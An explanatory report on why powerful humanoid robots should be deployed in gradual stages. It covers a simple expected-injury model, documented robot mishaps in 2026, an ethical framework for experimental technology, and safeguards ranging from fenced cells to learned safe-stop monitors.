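# Gradual, staged deployment of powerful robots as a precaution against unforeseen failures

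## What humanoid robots are and what staged deployment means

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with a torso, two arms, some kind of head and usually two legs, although several makers put the upper body on a wheeled base. "Android" is an older word for much the same thing. Makers use this shape because stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools suit human bodies. A robot with the same reach and gait could in principle take over many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Ten years ago these robots were confined to laboratories and competitions, but makers now ship several thousand a month.

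In staged deployment, a developer releases a few humanoid robots in limited settings, then more in wider ones, and decides between steps whether to expand, hold or withdraw. The aim is for unforeseen faults to appear while few people are within reach. The same precaution could apply to much of what engineers now call physical AI. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, defines the term as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. Humanoids are a demanding case because they combine strength with unpredictability.

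### What makes a robot powerful

In this report, a "powerful" robot is one that can badly hurt people around it in a way its maker had not identified beforehand. Its mass, joint force, mobility and control by a learned policy (software produced by training rather than written rule by rule) all contribute.

The G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics and common at shows, weighs 35 kg, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). Other models are far heavier. John Keilman of the Wall Street Journal, in a July 2026 article carried by Mint, put some of them near 200 pounds, or about 90 kg. Their height makes that weight dangerous even when they are doing nothing, because they can fall. If an 80 kg robot's centre of mass is one metre above the floor, a fall releases up to 80 × 9.8 × 1 ≈ 780 joules, about the energy of a seven-kilogram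 bowling ball dropped from more than eleven metres.

Joint force matters because the motors that lift a load at human speed deliver the same torque in a collision. Frank Landymore reported in Futurism that a whistleblower at the American company Figure AI had warned that its robots could crush a human skull. The whistleblower also described a robot that malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and left a deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. This is one person's allegation, but the mechanics behind it are ordinary. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal points out that present robot bodies are stiff and heavy compared with ours, so a small error can do damage on contact. Most of their control software steers the positions of body parts and regulates force only indirectly. A hand moving to a given point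 therefore keeps pressing towards it when a person is in the way, unless springy motors or a separate safeguard make it yield. Moving slowly avoids much of this problem, which is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas slows down to grasp car parts but moves fluidly when it touches only the floor.

Humanoid robots move among people on legs or wheels. Those with legs need power just to stand. Cutting the power is a normal way to stop an industrial arm in an emergency. "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva told Keilman. Neura Robotics, a German firm, says it designed its 80 kg model to collapse onto itself when it cannot recover its balance. Dexmate, in California, replaced legs with a wheeled base and put the battery low in it. Stopping a two-legged robot without harming it or the people nearby is still an open design problem, and the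 International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does not expect to publish its standard on loss of stability until mid-2028.

A learned policy is a rule for turning a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers used to coordinate each movement with hand-written algorithms and simplified equations of the robot's physics, such as treating a leg as an inverted pendulum. Now they run many simulations of the robot, in which a neural network learns the policy by trial and error. Because nobody wrote the policy line by line, nobody can read through it and list what the robot will do. Developers can test it in many situations, but they can't test every combination of floor, lighting, load and bystanders. When Quanta Magazine asked whether two of the best-known humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably", and Scott Kuindersma,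 who recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved.

A trained network can give the same output for the same input every time, so it is a little misleading to call older robots "deterministic" and newer ones "probabilistic", as Keilman and others in the industry often do. But a shop or a kitchen never presents exactly the same input twice, and a small difference in what the cameras see may produce a large difference in what the arm does.

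A fenced industrial arm can be heavier and stronger than any humanoid, and factories have used such arms for decades. The arm is bolted to the floor and repeats motions that a programmer wrote, so an engineer can map the whole volume it will sweep and fence it off. Arms do kill people, but mostly inside the fence. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the death of a 63-year-old worker in March 2018. After adjusting a sensor inside a robot cell, the worker had the operator restart the line, watched two complete cycles, and was struck by an arm after stepping into one robot's area during the third. Infobae recounts a similar accident at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, where an arm that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer after someone had left one of three robots switched on. Both hazards were old and well understood. A humanoid that does varied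 work among people has no fixed volume to fence, and its maker has no complete list of the motions it will make.

### The vocabulary of staged deployment

Suppose a company wants its humanoids to carry boxes in warehouses. *Staged deployment* would mean using five robots in one building, then fifty in three, then five hundred, with a real possibility of stopping at each step. A *gate* is the test or evidence required before the next stage begins. For example, the company might require 20,000 robot-hours without a fall near a person. A *robot-hour* is one robot working for one hour, so ten robots on eight-hour shifts accumulate 400 robot-hours in five days, while a thousand robots accumulate that many in 24 minutes.

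A robot's *operating conditions* are the places, tasks, people, speeds and loads it is currently approved for. For example, it might be allowed to carry boxes under 10 kg at walking pace, on level floors and around trained staff only. A *failure mode* is a way the robot can go wrong, such as letting go of a box when its lid comes loose. Before release, developers list the failure modes they can think of, with their causes and consequences, in a *hazard analysis*. An *unforeseen failure* is one missing from that analysis.

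A list of possible hazards can easily be incomplete. In Macau in March 2026, a woman looking at her phone noticed a humanoid robot standing behind her. It never touched her, but she needed hospital treatment after the fright, according to police comments to AFP reported in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. A thorough engineer could have listed collisions, falls and trapped fingers and still omitted the risk of frightening someone.

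### The argument for starting small

The case for going slowly has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers cannot predict every way in which a powerful robot can fail.
2. Use reveals failures that analysis and testing missed.
3. Until someone notices a fault and corrects it, the harm grows with the number of robots that expose people to it.
4. So early use should be small, and should widen only as evidence comes in.

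Few roboticists would dispute the claim about prediction, but they disagree about how worrying it is. Hurst recalls that Gill Pratt, who managed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by a US military research agency, feared that engineers would use machine learning to make robots walk before they understood how walking works. Hurst thinks this is more or less what happened. Pratt remembers the conversation differently, and told Quanta Magazine that performance might get ahead of formal understanding but that this was no cause for worry. The argument for staged deployment relies only on the point they share, that robots' performance can get ahead of engineers' understanding.

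Working in shops exposes weaknesses in robots' reliability that laboratory benchmarks cannot cover, because the stock keeps changing and the robots run around the clock, according to a summary of market data by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). But people learn from a fault only if somebody investigates it and shares the result. At a live demonstration in China in 2026, a humanoid kicked towards the engineer operating it, then kicked again and sent the remote control flying. Neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause when Khaama Press published *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*, so other operators of similar robots learned only that such a thing can happen.

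The extra harm a fault causes in a larger fleet depends on the correction lag, which is the time from the first sign of the fault until the developer repairs it or withdraws the fleet. If the developer could recognise the fault at once and halt every robot within a minute, having many robots in use would add little harm, but with a lag of weeks it would add a great deal.

The conclusion also holds only if the harm avoided outweighs any good the robots would have done in the meantime, and that assumption is missing from the list. The conclusion sets no number, so "small" could mean five robots or five thousand.

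Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, applied the same reasoning to the company's self-driving taxis, rather than its humanoid robot. "I think it's prudent for us to start with a small number," he told CNBC in May 2025, according to KUT News' *Elon Musk says Tesla's autonomous taxis will be on Austin streets* (2025). The plan was probably 10 cars for a week, then 20, 30 and 40, and about a thousand within a few months. Musk also limited the service to the parts of Austin "that are the safest", as quoted in Reuters' *Tesla on track to launch robotaxi trial in Austin, Texas* (2025). When the service opened that June, it had 10 or 12 cars inside a fixed map boundary, with staff monitoring them remotely and a person in each passenger seat in case of trouble, Fortune (2025) reported.

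The plan had stages and operating conditions, but Musk did not specify a gate in those interviews. He promised to watch the cars very carefully and gave a timetable, but did not say what result would keep the fleet at 20 cars.

Robotaxis are a useful but limited model for humanoid robots. Both run learned software around the public, and a company can add units of either faster than it can study them. But a car in trouble can usually brake to a stop, while a two-legged robot that loses power falls. Cars also have an established regulator. The US road safety agency was questioning Tesla about poor weather before its robotaxi service began, while the ISO panel on humanoid stability has not finished its work.

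### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, for a total above 38,000 in nine months, IT之家 reported on 4 December. Adding the 16,000 robots installed in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, gives roughly 54,000 since the start of that year, though some have no doubt broken or gone into storage.

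Research firms' counts of humanoid robots differ by thousands. IDC counted close to 25,000 for the first half of 2026, about 95% of them from Chinese manufacturers, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, according to *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026).

The firms disagree more sharply about what the robots are for. Counterpoint Research put more than 60% of first-half shipments in entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, with 19% in service and guiding, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics. IDC similarly found that about 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, assigned over 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses. Much of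 the gap may come from how the firms label uses, since a dancing robot that a company rents out by the day is both entertainment and commerce. The more detailed figures from Counterpoint and IDC are consistent with each other and are the safer guide, and they show that most humanoids do not yet do ordinary work.

Most of those that do are already at an early stage. Each of the workplace deployments that Sellers describes covers one task in one controlled area, and Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Most of the growth in the third quarter, however, came from public venues. The Chinese maker AgiBot alone expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Many of China's smaller shows have nothing resembling a gate. In the weekly China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) quotes an amusement-park manager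 who says that anyone able to afford a robot can go into the business. The price of one leading maker's humanoid had fallen to 99,000 yuan, roughly $15,000, by 2025. The manager's own park trains its operators and clears people away before large movements, but the trade has no common standard. The buyer, rather than the maker, sets the operating conditions, and barriers, minders and age limits are voluntary.

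Makers told Keilman in July 2026 that they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. A month later the Chinese press reported that on 12 November 2025 a Unitree robot had kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). The museum said that the employee at the remote control had misjudged the safe distance. Whether this counts as serious depends partly on the definition, since the teeth were milk teeth, but she faces years of treatment for the scar. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes her as "seriously injured". The makers may well have been sincere, but their knowledge is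 a weak measure of what their robots have done, since this injury happened at a customer's customer and took nine months to reach the newspapers.

Other cases were milder, with no deaths reported. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid colliding with an elderly spectator in Chengdu early in 2026. In March, another hit a child in the face with its arm in a Shaanxi shopping mall and kept dancing, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). In June, a robot doing martial-arts moves in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. His mother said he was not seriously harmed, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the cause as not established. Infobae's round-up from November includes a workplace video in which a humanoid of unknown make thrashes about and hits several people,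 with no serious injuries reported.

The failure here was in the operating conditions, and hardly any of it was unforeseen in the strict sense. A spinning kick beside a ring of small children is an obvious hazard, and the girl's family says the museum had no barrier, warning line or anyone standing guard. The museum has since reviewed its safety measures and kept the robot on show, mostly for dancing and simple hand gestures, according to 世界新聞網's *女童看表演遭宇樹機器人踢斷牙、臉留疤 談了9個月終和解* (2026).

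## Why a small fleet limits the harm from an unknown fault

Suppose every humanoid in a fleet has the same unknown fault, which injures people an average of *r* times per robot-hour. The fleet has *N* robots, and each works *h* hours a day. The first injury alerts the developer, who then needs *L* days (the correction lag) to repair the fault or withdraw the robots.

Together the robots work *Nh* robot-hours a day, so they cause *rNh* injuries a day on average. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for the first is 1/(*rNh*) days. The robots then keep working for *L* more days and cause a further *rNhL* injuries on average. Counting the first one as well:

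expected injuries = 1 + *rNhL*

With ten-hour working days and a 30-day lag, the formula gives these results for a fairly common fault and a very rare one.

| Fault rate | Robots | Average wait for first injury | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 robot-hours | 100 | 100 days | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 robot-hours | 100,000 | 0.1 day (one working hour) | 301 |
| 1 in 100 million robot-hours | 100 | 100,000 days (about 274 years) | 1.0003 |
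| 1 in 100 million robot-hours | 100,000 | 100 days | 1.3 |

On average, a fleet of any size does the same amount of work before the first injury. For the common fault, that is 100,000 robot-hours, which takes 100 robots 100 days and 100,000 robots one hour. By then the large fleet has done no more harm than the small one, and its developer has found the fault much sooner. All the extra harm comes afterwards, because the large fleet works another 30 million robot-hours before the correction arrives.

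Both fleet sizes are realistic. 经济参考报's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026) reports that AgiBot planned to have 100 of its G2 humanoids in factory work by the third quarter of 2026. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry expects the country's makers to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. That forecast may be too high, because the ministry's count for the first half of the year, over 40,000, is nearly twice what Counterpoint Research found had shipped worldwide. The forecast also covers many makers, whose robots would not all have the same fault.

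### Growing in steps and correcting faster

Common faults turn up while a fleet is small, so the faults that remain when it reaches 100,000 robots should be rare. The last row of the table shows that a rare fault can be found in a big fleet with little harm. A common fault in a big fleet is dangerous, and this can happen if a developer expands the fleet before the fault has had time to appear.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of longer stages. Suppose each stage lasts *T* days and the next has *g* times as many robots. The worst fault for this plan takes about *T* days on average to appear in the earlier stage, since a more common fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would do less harm later. This fault has a 37% chance of not appearing in the earlier stage. If it doesn't, it causes about *gL*/*T* further injuries during the correction lag in the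 next stage.

With tenfold growth, a 30-day lag and 100-day stages, that comes to three further injuries, or 1.1 after allowing for the chance that the fault appeared earlier. A developer who jumped straight from 100 robots to 100,000 after the same 100 days would face 300 further injuries, or 110 after the same allowance. Going through fleets of 1,000 and 10,000 first would take 200 days longer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the robots would have done in those 200 days, but staging greatly reduces the harm from a single fault.

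The number of robots and the correction lag appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the lag prevents as many injuries as halving the fleet. With 100,000 robots and the common fault, a lag of one day would mean 11 injuries instead of 301. To match the small fleet's 1.3 injuries, the developer would have to halt every robot within 18 working minutes of the first injury. A developer who can halt them that quickly has much less reason to deploy gradually.

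Operators can halt a fleet without understanding the fault, and once the robots have stopped, they can spend months diagnosing it without anyone else being hurt. But the robots have to be stopped safely, since cutting power to thousands of two-legged robots at once would cause falls.

The lag depends partly on who owns the robots. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after a software fault led them to ignore road-closure signs. Waymo operates its own cars, so it can change their software or keep them off the road. A maker that has sold humanoids to museums, shopping malls and rental firms may not know where they are.

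Hardware faults take longer to correct than software faults because somebody has to replace the part. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells battery testing, reports that fast charging, small manufacturing defects and unexpected uses exposed faults in e-bike and scooter batteries that laboratory tests had missed. Several makers had to recall products. Many manufacturers had not expected water to get in, but this became a leading cause of failures in use. Humanoids also carry large batteries near people, and a software update cannot repair a battery damaged by water.

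### When one accident is not enough

One injury may not reveal a fault, because the operator may blame a careless spectator or the developer may never hear about it. If the developer recognises the fault only after *k* injuries, the expected total becomes *k* + *rNhL* and the average wait becomes *k*/(*rNh*) days.

With *k* = 10 and the common fault, the big fleet causes 310 injuries and the developer recognises the fault after about a day. The small fleet causes 10.3 injuries, about 300 fewer, but recognition takes 1,000 days. A 100-day stage would probably end after one or two injuries, with nobody aware of a fault, and the developer would expand the fleet with the fault still in place. Slow recognition therefore most undermines the early stages, whose purpose is to find faults.

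The expected harm also depends on how ownership is divided. If 100 operators each have one robot with the same fault and never share information about accidents, each will act only after an accident of its own. The expected total is then 100.3 injuries, compared with 1.3 if one operator runs all 100 robots. Dividing robots among many operators therefore limits harm the way a small fleet does only if all their accidents are reported to the same place. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) cites company records showing that China had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental by April 2026, so the robot performance trade is close to the case of many separate operators.

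Near misses could reveal some of the faults that would otherwise be discovered through injuries. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 events in which humanoids hurt or endangered people, from 48 research papers, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Two coders labelled the warning signs before each event, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso. About 73% of the accidents had at least two overlapping signs within roughly a second. A computer could record what happened in that time, even though a bystander would have little chance to move.

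Suppose nine near misses happen for every injury and the developer takes each as seriously as an injury. With 100 robots and the common fault, the first warning then comes after ten days on average, and the expected number of injuries falls from 1.3 to 0.4. With 100,000 robots, the number hardly changes, from 301 to 300.1, because almost all the injuries happen during the correction lag. Treating near misses this seriously also risks false alarms. Wen looked only at events that ended in a hazard, so the data cannot show how often a foot slips harmlessly, and investigating every slip might take up most of the developer's time.

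The formula also assumes that the developer can repair the fault or withdraw the robots, and that injuries are independent. If the developer can do neither, injuries continue at *rNh* a day indefinitely. Injuries are not independent if, for example, a bad software update makes a thousand robots fail in the same minute. Most of the harm then occurs before anyone can react, and a small fleet helps only because fewer robots can fail.

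### What people learned from the mishaps of 2026

Early in 2026, a humanoid robot dancing for diners at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, moved too close to a table and knocked dishes and chopsticks to the floor. Three employees struggled to restrain it, ducking its arms, while one of them tried to reach its control app. Ngo (2026) reports in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* that, according to an employee, someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance.

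Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. It said staff had moved the robot closer to the table at a guest's request, outside its usual setting, and it did not have enough space. HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc* (2026) also quotes Joanna Stern, a technology analyst at NBC News, who said the robot should have an emergency stop but the employees did not seem to know how to use it.

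These explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different repair: a lock on the vigorous dance, a minimum distance from tables, or training in the emergency stop. The accident exposed all three problems and did no harm beyond some spilled sauce. The restaurant put the robot back to work near the entrance. None of the press accounts mentions an investigation or a warning to other owners.

The kick in Xinjiang that June left even less to learn from. It happened at an amusement park in the Urumqi botanical garden. The maker had not commented, and the accounts disagree on what the robot did after the kick. According to 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), it stopped performing at once and backed away. According to Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* (2026), it regained its balance and carried on with the routine. An engineer would want to know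 which account is right, because stopping could mean that the robot or its operator had noticed the contact.

A parent complained that staff had not reacted, and the family went to the police. The park posted joke videos of the robot wearing a placard that blamed its kung-fu master, and hung up when a newspaper called. But the park paused the show, according to Chinese state media cited in East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026).

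Other accidents suggest that operators were encountering the same problems separately. 中国新闻周刊 reported that the humanoid that hit an elderly spectator in Chengdu had left its planned path during a show. Around September, a robot dancing in a shopping mall in Hunan walked towards the audience and toppled forward. A mother who shielded her four-year-old daughter was hit on the nose, which her doctor expects to scar, according to 母 (2026), in *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当*. Neither venue had a solid barrier. No one seems to have been in a position to check whether the two robots had a common fault, and none has been shown.

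In March, a robot's leg hit a boy during a martial-arts routine in Linyi, Shandong. This accident is harder to blame on the venue, because staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back before the boy crossed the line. 胡 reports that, according to the rental company, the robot could not break off the routine in time once it had received a command. If other robots of the same model have this limitation, every operator using one near children needed to know.

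Sometimes the delay in correcting a fault began with the first injury. According to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), the robot at the Xiangyang museum kicked the five-year-old girl while staff were still rehearsing a show that had not formally opened. The museum announced the opening of its humanoid exhibit exactly a month later. The accident did not reach the newspapers for nine months, and for other venues that time counts as part of the correction lag. At the table's common fault rate, every thousand robots working ten-hour days would cause about 27 injuries in nine months. Show robots work far fewer hours, and no public count of those hours exists, so the real rate is unknown.

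Few people have the job of collecting these lessons. After a road accident in China, the traffic police issue a finding that divides responsibility. Robot accidents usually have no trusted third party to do this, so victims have to sue, according to the lawyer Luo Sikai. Insurers have almost no claims history for setting premiums, and makers may not want to share their data. The AI Incident Database collects cases, but its entry on the Urumqi kick relies on press reports.

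The best counterexample is Beijing's Yizhuang district, where officials have since August let three companies put on robot shows under a "sandbox" permit, a trial approval for activities that existing rules do not fit. The companies must file every show in advance, provide trained safety officers, install cameras and share the robots' operating status live, according to *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化* (韩, 岳 and 皇甫, 2026). One office can therefore monitor several fleets. The scheme still covers only a small part of the trade. In the first week of October, shows promoted by one rental platform used nearly 1,000 robots in about ten cities.

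National rules are further off. China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids on 2 December, including one for mechanical safety, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). The proposed ethics standard would give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier, making a faulty batch easier to trace. But the ministry was asking only whether to start drafting the standards, and drafting each one is scheduled to take 18 months. At the output it forecasts for 2026, makers would build another 150,000 humanoids in that time.

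### Have the bystanders agreed to this?

If developers expect use to reveal unknown faults, early deployment is a kind of experiment on the people nearby. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, set out conditions for doing this responsibly. He calls a technology experimental when people have used it too little to judge its risks and benefits from experience, which is true of most humanoid robots.

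The paper starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a theorist of technology policy. People can change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. The 16 conditions adapt four principles of medical ethics to this process.

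| Principle | Conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give those people influence; let them withdraw |
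| Justice | Exclude, protect or particularly benefit vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Van de Poel treats each of these as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, and expects people to revise the list as they use it.

In this framework, the purpose of scaling up deliberately is to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. The injury formula supports the first aim, but learning also requires monitoring and someone responsible for acting on the results. In many places, China's robot shows have grown without either. The fleet grew through thousands of separate purchases, and no one had to decide that it was ready.

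Both the injury and the decision to deploy can be hard to reverse. A scar is permanent, so the injured person can only be compensated, and in Xiangyang a settlement took nine months. A deployment gets harder to reverse as businesses come to rely on the robots. The formula treats the number of robots and the correction lag as unrelated, but if a fleet ten times larger also takes ten times as long to withdraw, the harm during the lag grows a hundredfold.

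Consent is the most difficult condition. Van de Poel argues that asking everyone individually would often be impossible, because nobody can list all the people a new technology will affect. It would also give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. The information needed for informed consent may not exist either, since the risks are partly unknown. The framework therefore relies on collective approval, and gives people the rights to be informed, to have a say and to withdraw, to protect them from a majority that would sacrifice a few.

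By that standard, most bystanders to early humanoids have not consented. Spectators who gather around a dancing robot have agreed to watch it, but probably not to the chance that it will walk into them. The woman in Macau who found a robot behind her had not even agreed to watch. The girl in Xiangyang was on a kindergarten trip, and the show had not opened yet. 母 reports that more than 80% of the audience at the October shows were families with children, and that some venues had no physical barrier. Holding shows for families without a barrier fails the condition on vulnerable people, whether or not the audience consented.

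Beijing's permits come closest to collective approval, though an administrative bureau is not obviously the democratically legitimate body van de Poel has in mind. China's science ministry has also issued guidelines for robot research that call for informed consent, a way for humans to stop a robot, and extra protection for children, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* (2026). The guidelines apply to development, and the article mentions no limit on how many robots a company may release or how fast.

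Real consent is easier to get with a small fleet. A company with five robots in one warehouse can name everyone who works near them, explain that some faults are probably still unknown, and offer other work to anyone who refuses. Employees may still feel unable to refuse, so the company must not penalize anyone who does. If it had five thousand robots in shopping malls, the company could not identify everyone it would need to ask.

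## The stages, from fenced cell to home, and what limits harm at each

A developer whose first few humanoids have worked without trouble can expand in at least six ways: add robots, let people come closer, give the robots more tasks, allow more force or speed, reduce human control, or move to a different kind of site. The injury formula, 1 + *rNhL*, covers only the number of robots. Each of the other changes can alter the fault rate *r* and introduce new failure modes.

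| What widens | Example of one step | What it may newly expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | From 5 to 50 in the same building | Rarer faults; robots blocking one another |
| Nearness to people | Removing a fence but keeping a minimum distance | Failure to detect a person; falls onto people |
| Range of tasks | From closed boxes to open bins | Spilled contents |
| Force and speed | From 15 kg loads to 20 kg | Harder impacts; poorer balance |
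| Autonomy | From remote control to a supervised learned policy | Mistakes that the operator would have avoided |
| Kind of site | From a warehouse to a hospital storeroom | Unfamiliar floors, lighting and people |

Changing one limit at a time makes a failure easier to trace. Suppose a company removes the fence and raises the load limit in the same week, and its robots start falling three times as often. The cause could be the heavier loads, the people now crossing the robots' path, or a combination of the two, if the robots fall only when they swerve with a heavy load. Engineers would need more trials to find out. If only the load limit had changed, the company could restore the old limit and keep the robots working while it investigated. This would work even if the falls required both conditions, because removing one would stop them.

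Software updates complicate this because a newly trained policy may change how a robot moves in every task. Installing one in the middle of a stage in effect changes everything at once. The developer could keep the old version on half the robots for comparison, but not if the update repairs a dangerous fault.

Changing one thing at a time is also slow. If each stage lasts 100 days, one step in each of the six takes 600 days. A company with several similar sites can save time by trying heavier loads at one and more robots at another, then combining the changes once both have gone well.

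The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) describes a plan that changes almost nothing but the robot's autonomy. AIR, its wheeled humanoid, starts every factory job under a human operator's control. The software learns from recordings of that work until the robot can do the task itself, typically within a month. The task and site stay the same throughout, and the operator stays on hand for anything unfamiliar.

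### The fenced cell

A fence protects people even from faults that nobody has thought of. If the robot falls, throws its load or swings an arm the wrong way, a barrier that is strong enough and far enough away keeps the robot and its load from hitting anyone outside. The weak point is the door, because people sometimes have to go in to clear jams or make adjustments.

*Agility's Humanoid Deployment Process* describes three steps that Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the two-legged Digit, takes with each new customer. First, it recreates the customer's task at its own facility, in simulation and then physically, with the same obstacles and loads. Second, it runs the robots in a cordoned area of the customer's building, away from the production line. Third, the robots join the live line, still inside a fenced workcell. By the end of the pilot, the customer has 90 days of operating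 data.

Those data cover uptime, throughput, reliability and return on investment, so the gate at the end is mainly commercial. The closest thing to a safety gate is an inspection of the workcell by a testing laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency. Agility Robotics reports that its cells have passed, but in describing the process it does not state what rate of falls or near misses would stop a robot from advancing.

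The company's history shows why it needed the fence. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a risk they had not accounted for, because the robot fell over whenever it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Agility then added a separate onboard safety computer that can step in when the main control system makes a mistake. It also added a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power, and gave customers' staff a handheld control for intervening. The company still did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so it kept the robots in their cells.

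By September 2026, Digit robots had worked more than 65,000 hours and were in use at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Those hours are useful evidence about falls, dropped bins and lost connections, which can happen whether or not anyone is near, but little evidence about how people behave around an unfenced robot or whether the robot would detect someone crouching behind a pallet.

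Fences also limit the size of a fleet. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If those figures are in feet, 150 such cells would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

### The shared work floor

Without a fence, the robot has to detect people and stop in time, and stopping is harder for a humanoid than for other machines. Cutting the power makes it fall, since it stays upright only by making constant small corrections at its joints. Locking the joints doesn't prevent the fall, because a rigid body that is off balance still topples. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall that starts five degrees from vertical reaches the floor in 1 to 1.5 seconds.

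*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. It compares humanoids with collaborative robots, the force-limited arms that already work near people in factories. Those arms are unlikely to injure anyone they touch, but a falling humanoid may trap a child, a pet or an elderly person it was not touching before it fell.

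A safe stop therefore needs a controller that keeps working after the alarm and can move the robot from its current posture to a stable one without hitting anything. From some postures, this may be impossible. The batteries, motors and sensors the controller relies on must also still work after the fault.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a program to recognise those postures in advance. They fixed one stopping routine, which brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground, and defined the chance that it succeeds:

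*V*(*x*) = probability that a stop begun in state *x* reaches the standing pose in time, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint pushed past its limit on the way

The monitor is a neural network that estimates *V*(*x*) while the robot works. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the robot could stop on its own before it reaches a posture from which stopping is unsafe. The team has not yet connected the monitor to the robot's controls in this way.

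For training, a Unitree G1 picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across a room and put it down. The researchers recorded its movements, loaded selected moments into a simulator, triggered an emergency stop from each one, and labelled the moment safe or unsafe according to what happened. On a real robot, they would have had to recreate the same posture for every trial, and failed stops would have damaged the robot.

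Stopping is easy at most moments in a task, and the network learns little from them. The researchers' method, PRISM, starts with three runs of the task and adds three more in each round, sampling most densely where the network's errors have been largest.

| Runs tested | Choice of training moments | Number of training moments | Safe moments recognised | Unsafe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
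| Simulated | PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated | Evenly spaced | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated | Evenly spaced | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |

PRISM almost matched the larger evenly spaced sample with about 40% less data. The real-robot test used five runs that the network had not seen, but the simulator determined which stops would have succeeded. The test therefore did not check the monitor against real emergency stops.

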